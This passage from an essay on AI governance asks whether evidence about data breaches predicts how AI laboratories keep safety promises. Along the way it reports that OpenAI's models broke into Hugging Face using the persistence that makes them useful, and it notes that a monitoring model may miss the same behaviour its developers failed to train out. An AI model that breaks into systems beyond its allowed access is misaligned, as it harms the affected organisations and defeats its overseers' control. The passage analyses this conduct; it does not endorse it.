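Outside checking can help even without a legal duty. A reviewer with access but no power to punish, such as METR at Anthropic, might add about ten percentage points to the 24-month estimate for recurring effort. The reviewer can't make anyone read the alerts, but a company that expects a published review has a reason to make sure someone reads them.

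### Whether breaches are the wrong comparison

Preventing breaches rarely makes a company's product worse: a hotel can improve its firewalls without affecting its rooms. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face using the same persistence and skill that make them useful to paying customers. Training a model to give up sooner may make it safer but harder to sell. If so, evidence about retailers and hospitals is of little use in predicting whether a laboratory will keep a promise that weakens its main product.

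Drug companies may then be a better comparison, because safety and sales compete within the same product. But Haunschild and colleagues found that drug companies' extra caution after a serious error weakened over time, which isn't much more encouraging. Drug companies also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new drug, which limits how far they can relax. None of the laws in the table requires a laboratory to get such approval.

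An AI laboratory can release several generations of models in two years, so a promise to test for one fault may become pointless when the fault disappears or the laboratory withdraws the product. If the laboratory then stopped testing, a strict reviewer would record a broken promise even though nobody had lost any protection.

AI could also make recurring effort easier to sustain. Much of the decay after breaches happens because people leave, get tired or have other work to do. Software that reads every alert doesn't have those problems and might keep running for years, as Google's automatic key replacement has. In that case, the estimates for recurring effort are too low. But somebody still has to act on what the software finds, and a monitoring model might miss the same behaviour that its developers failed to train out of their other models.

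People at AI laboratories may also care more about safety than people at an ordinary breached firm. The California complaint quotes OpenAI staff who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and fear of that is a stronger motive than most retailers have for protecting card numbers. The same complaint alleges that OpenAI's culture still put growth first. No court has tested that claim, but sincere concern among staff doesn't guarantee that managers will give them the time and money for safety work.

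These objections most weaken forecasts about restraint, because breached firms almost never promise to withhold their main product, so the estimate for restraint relies on calculations about launches and hardly at all on breach data. The objections matter much less for promises about security, such as isolating test environments, protecting model weights and responding to alerts, where a laboratory's work is much like a bank's or a hospital's. OpenAI carried on despite an early warning before its breach, much as OPM had.
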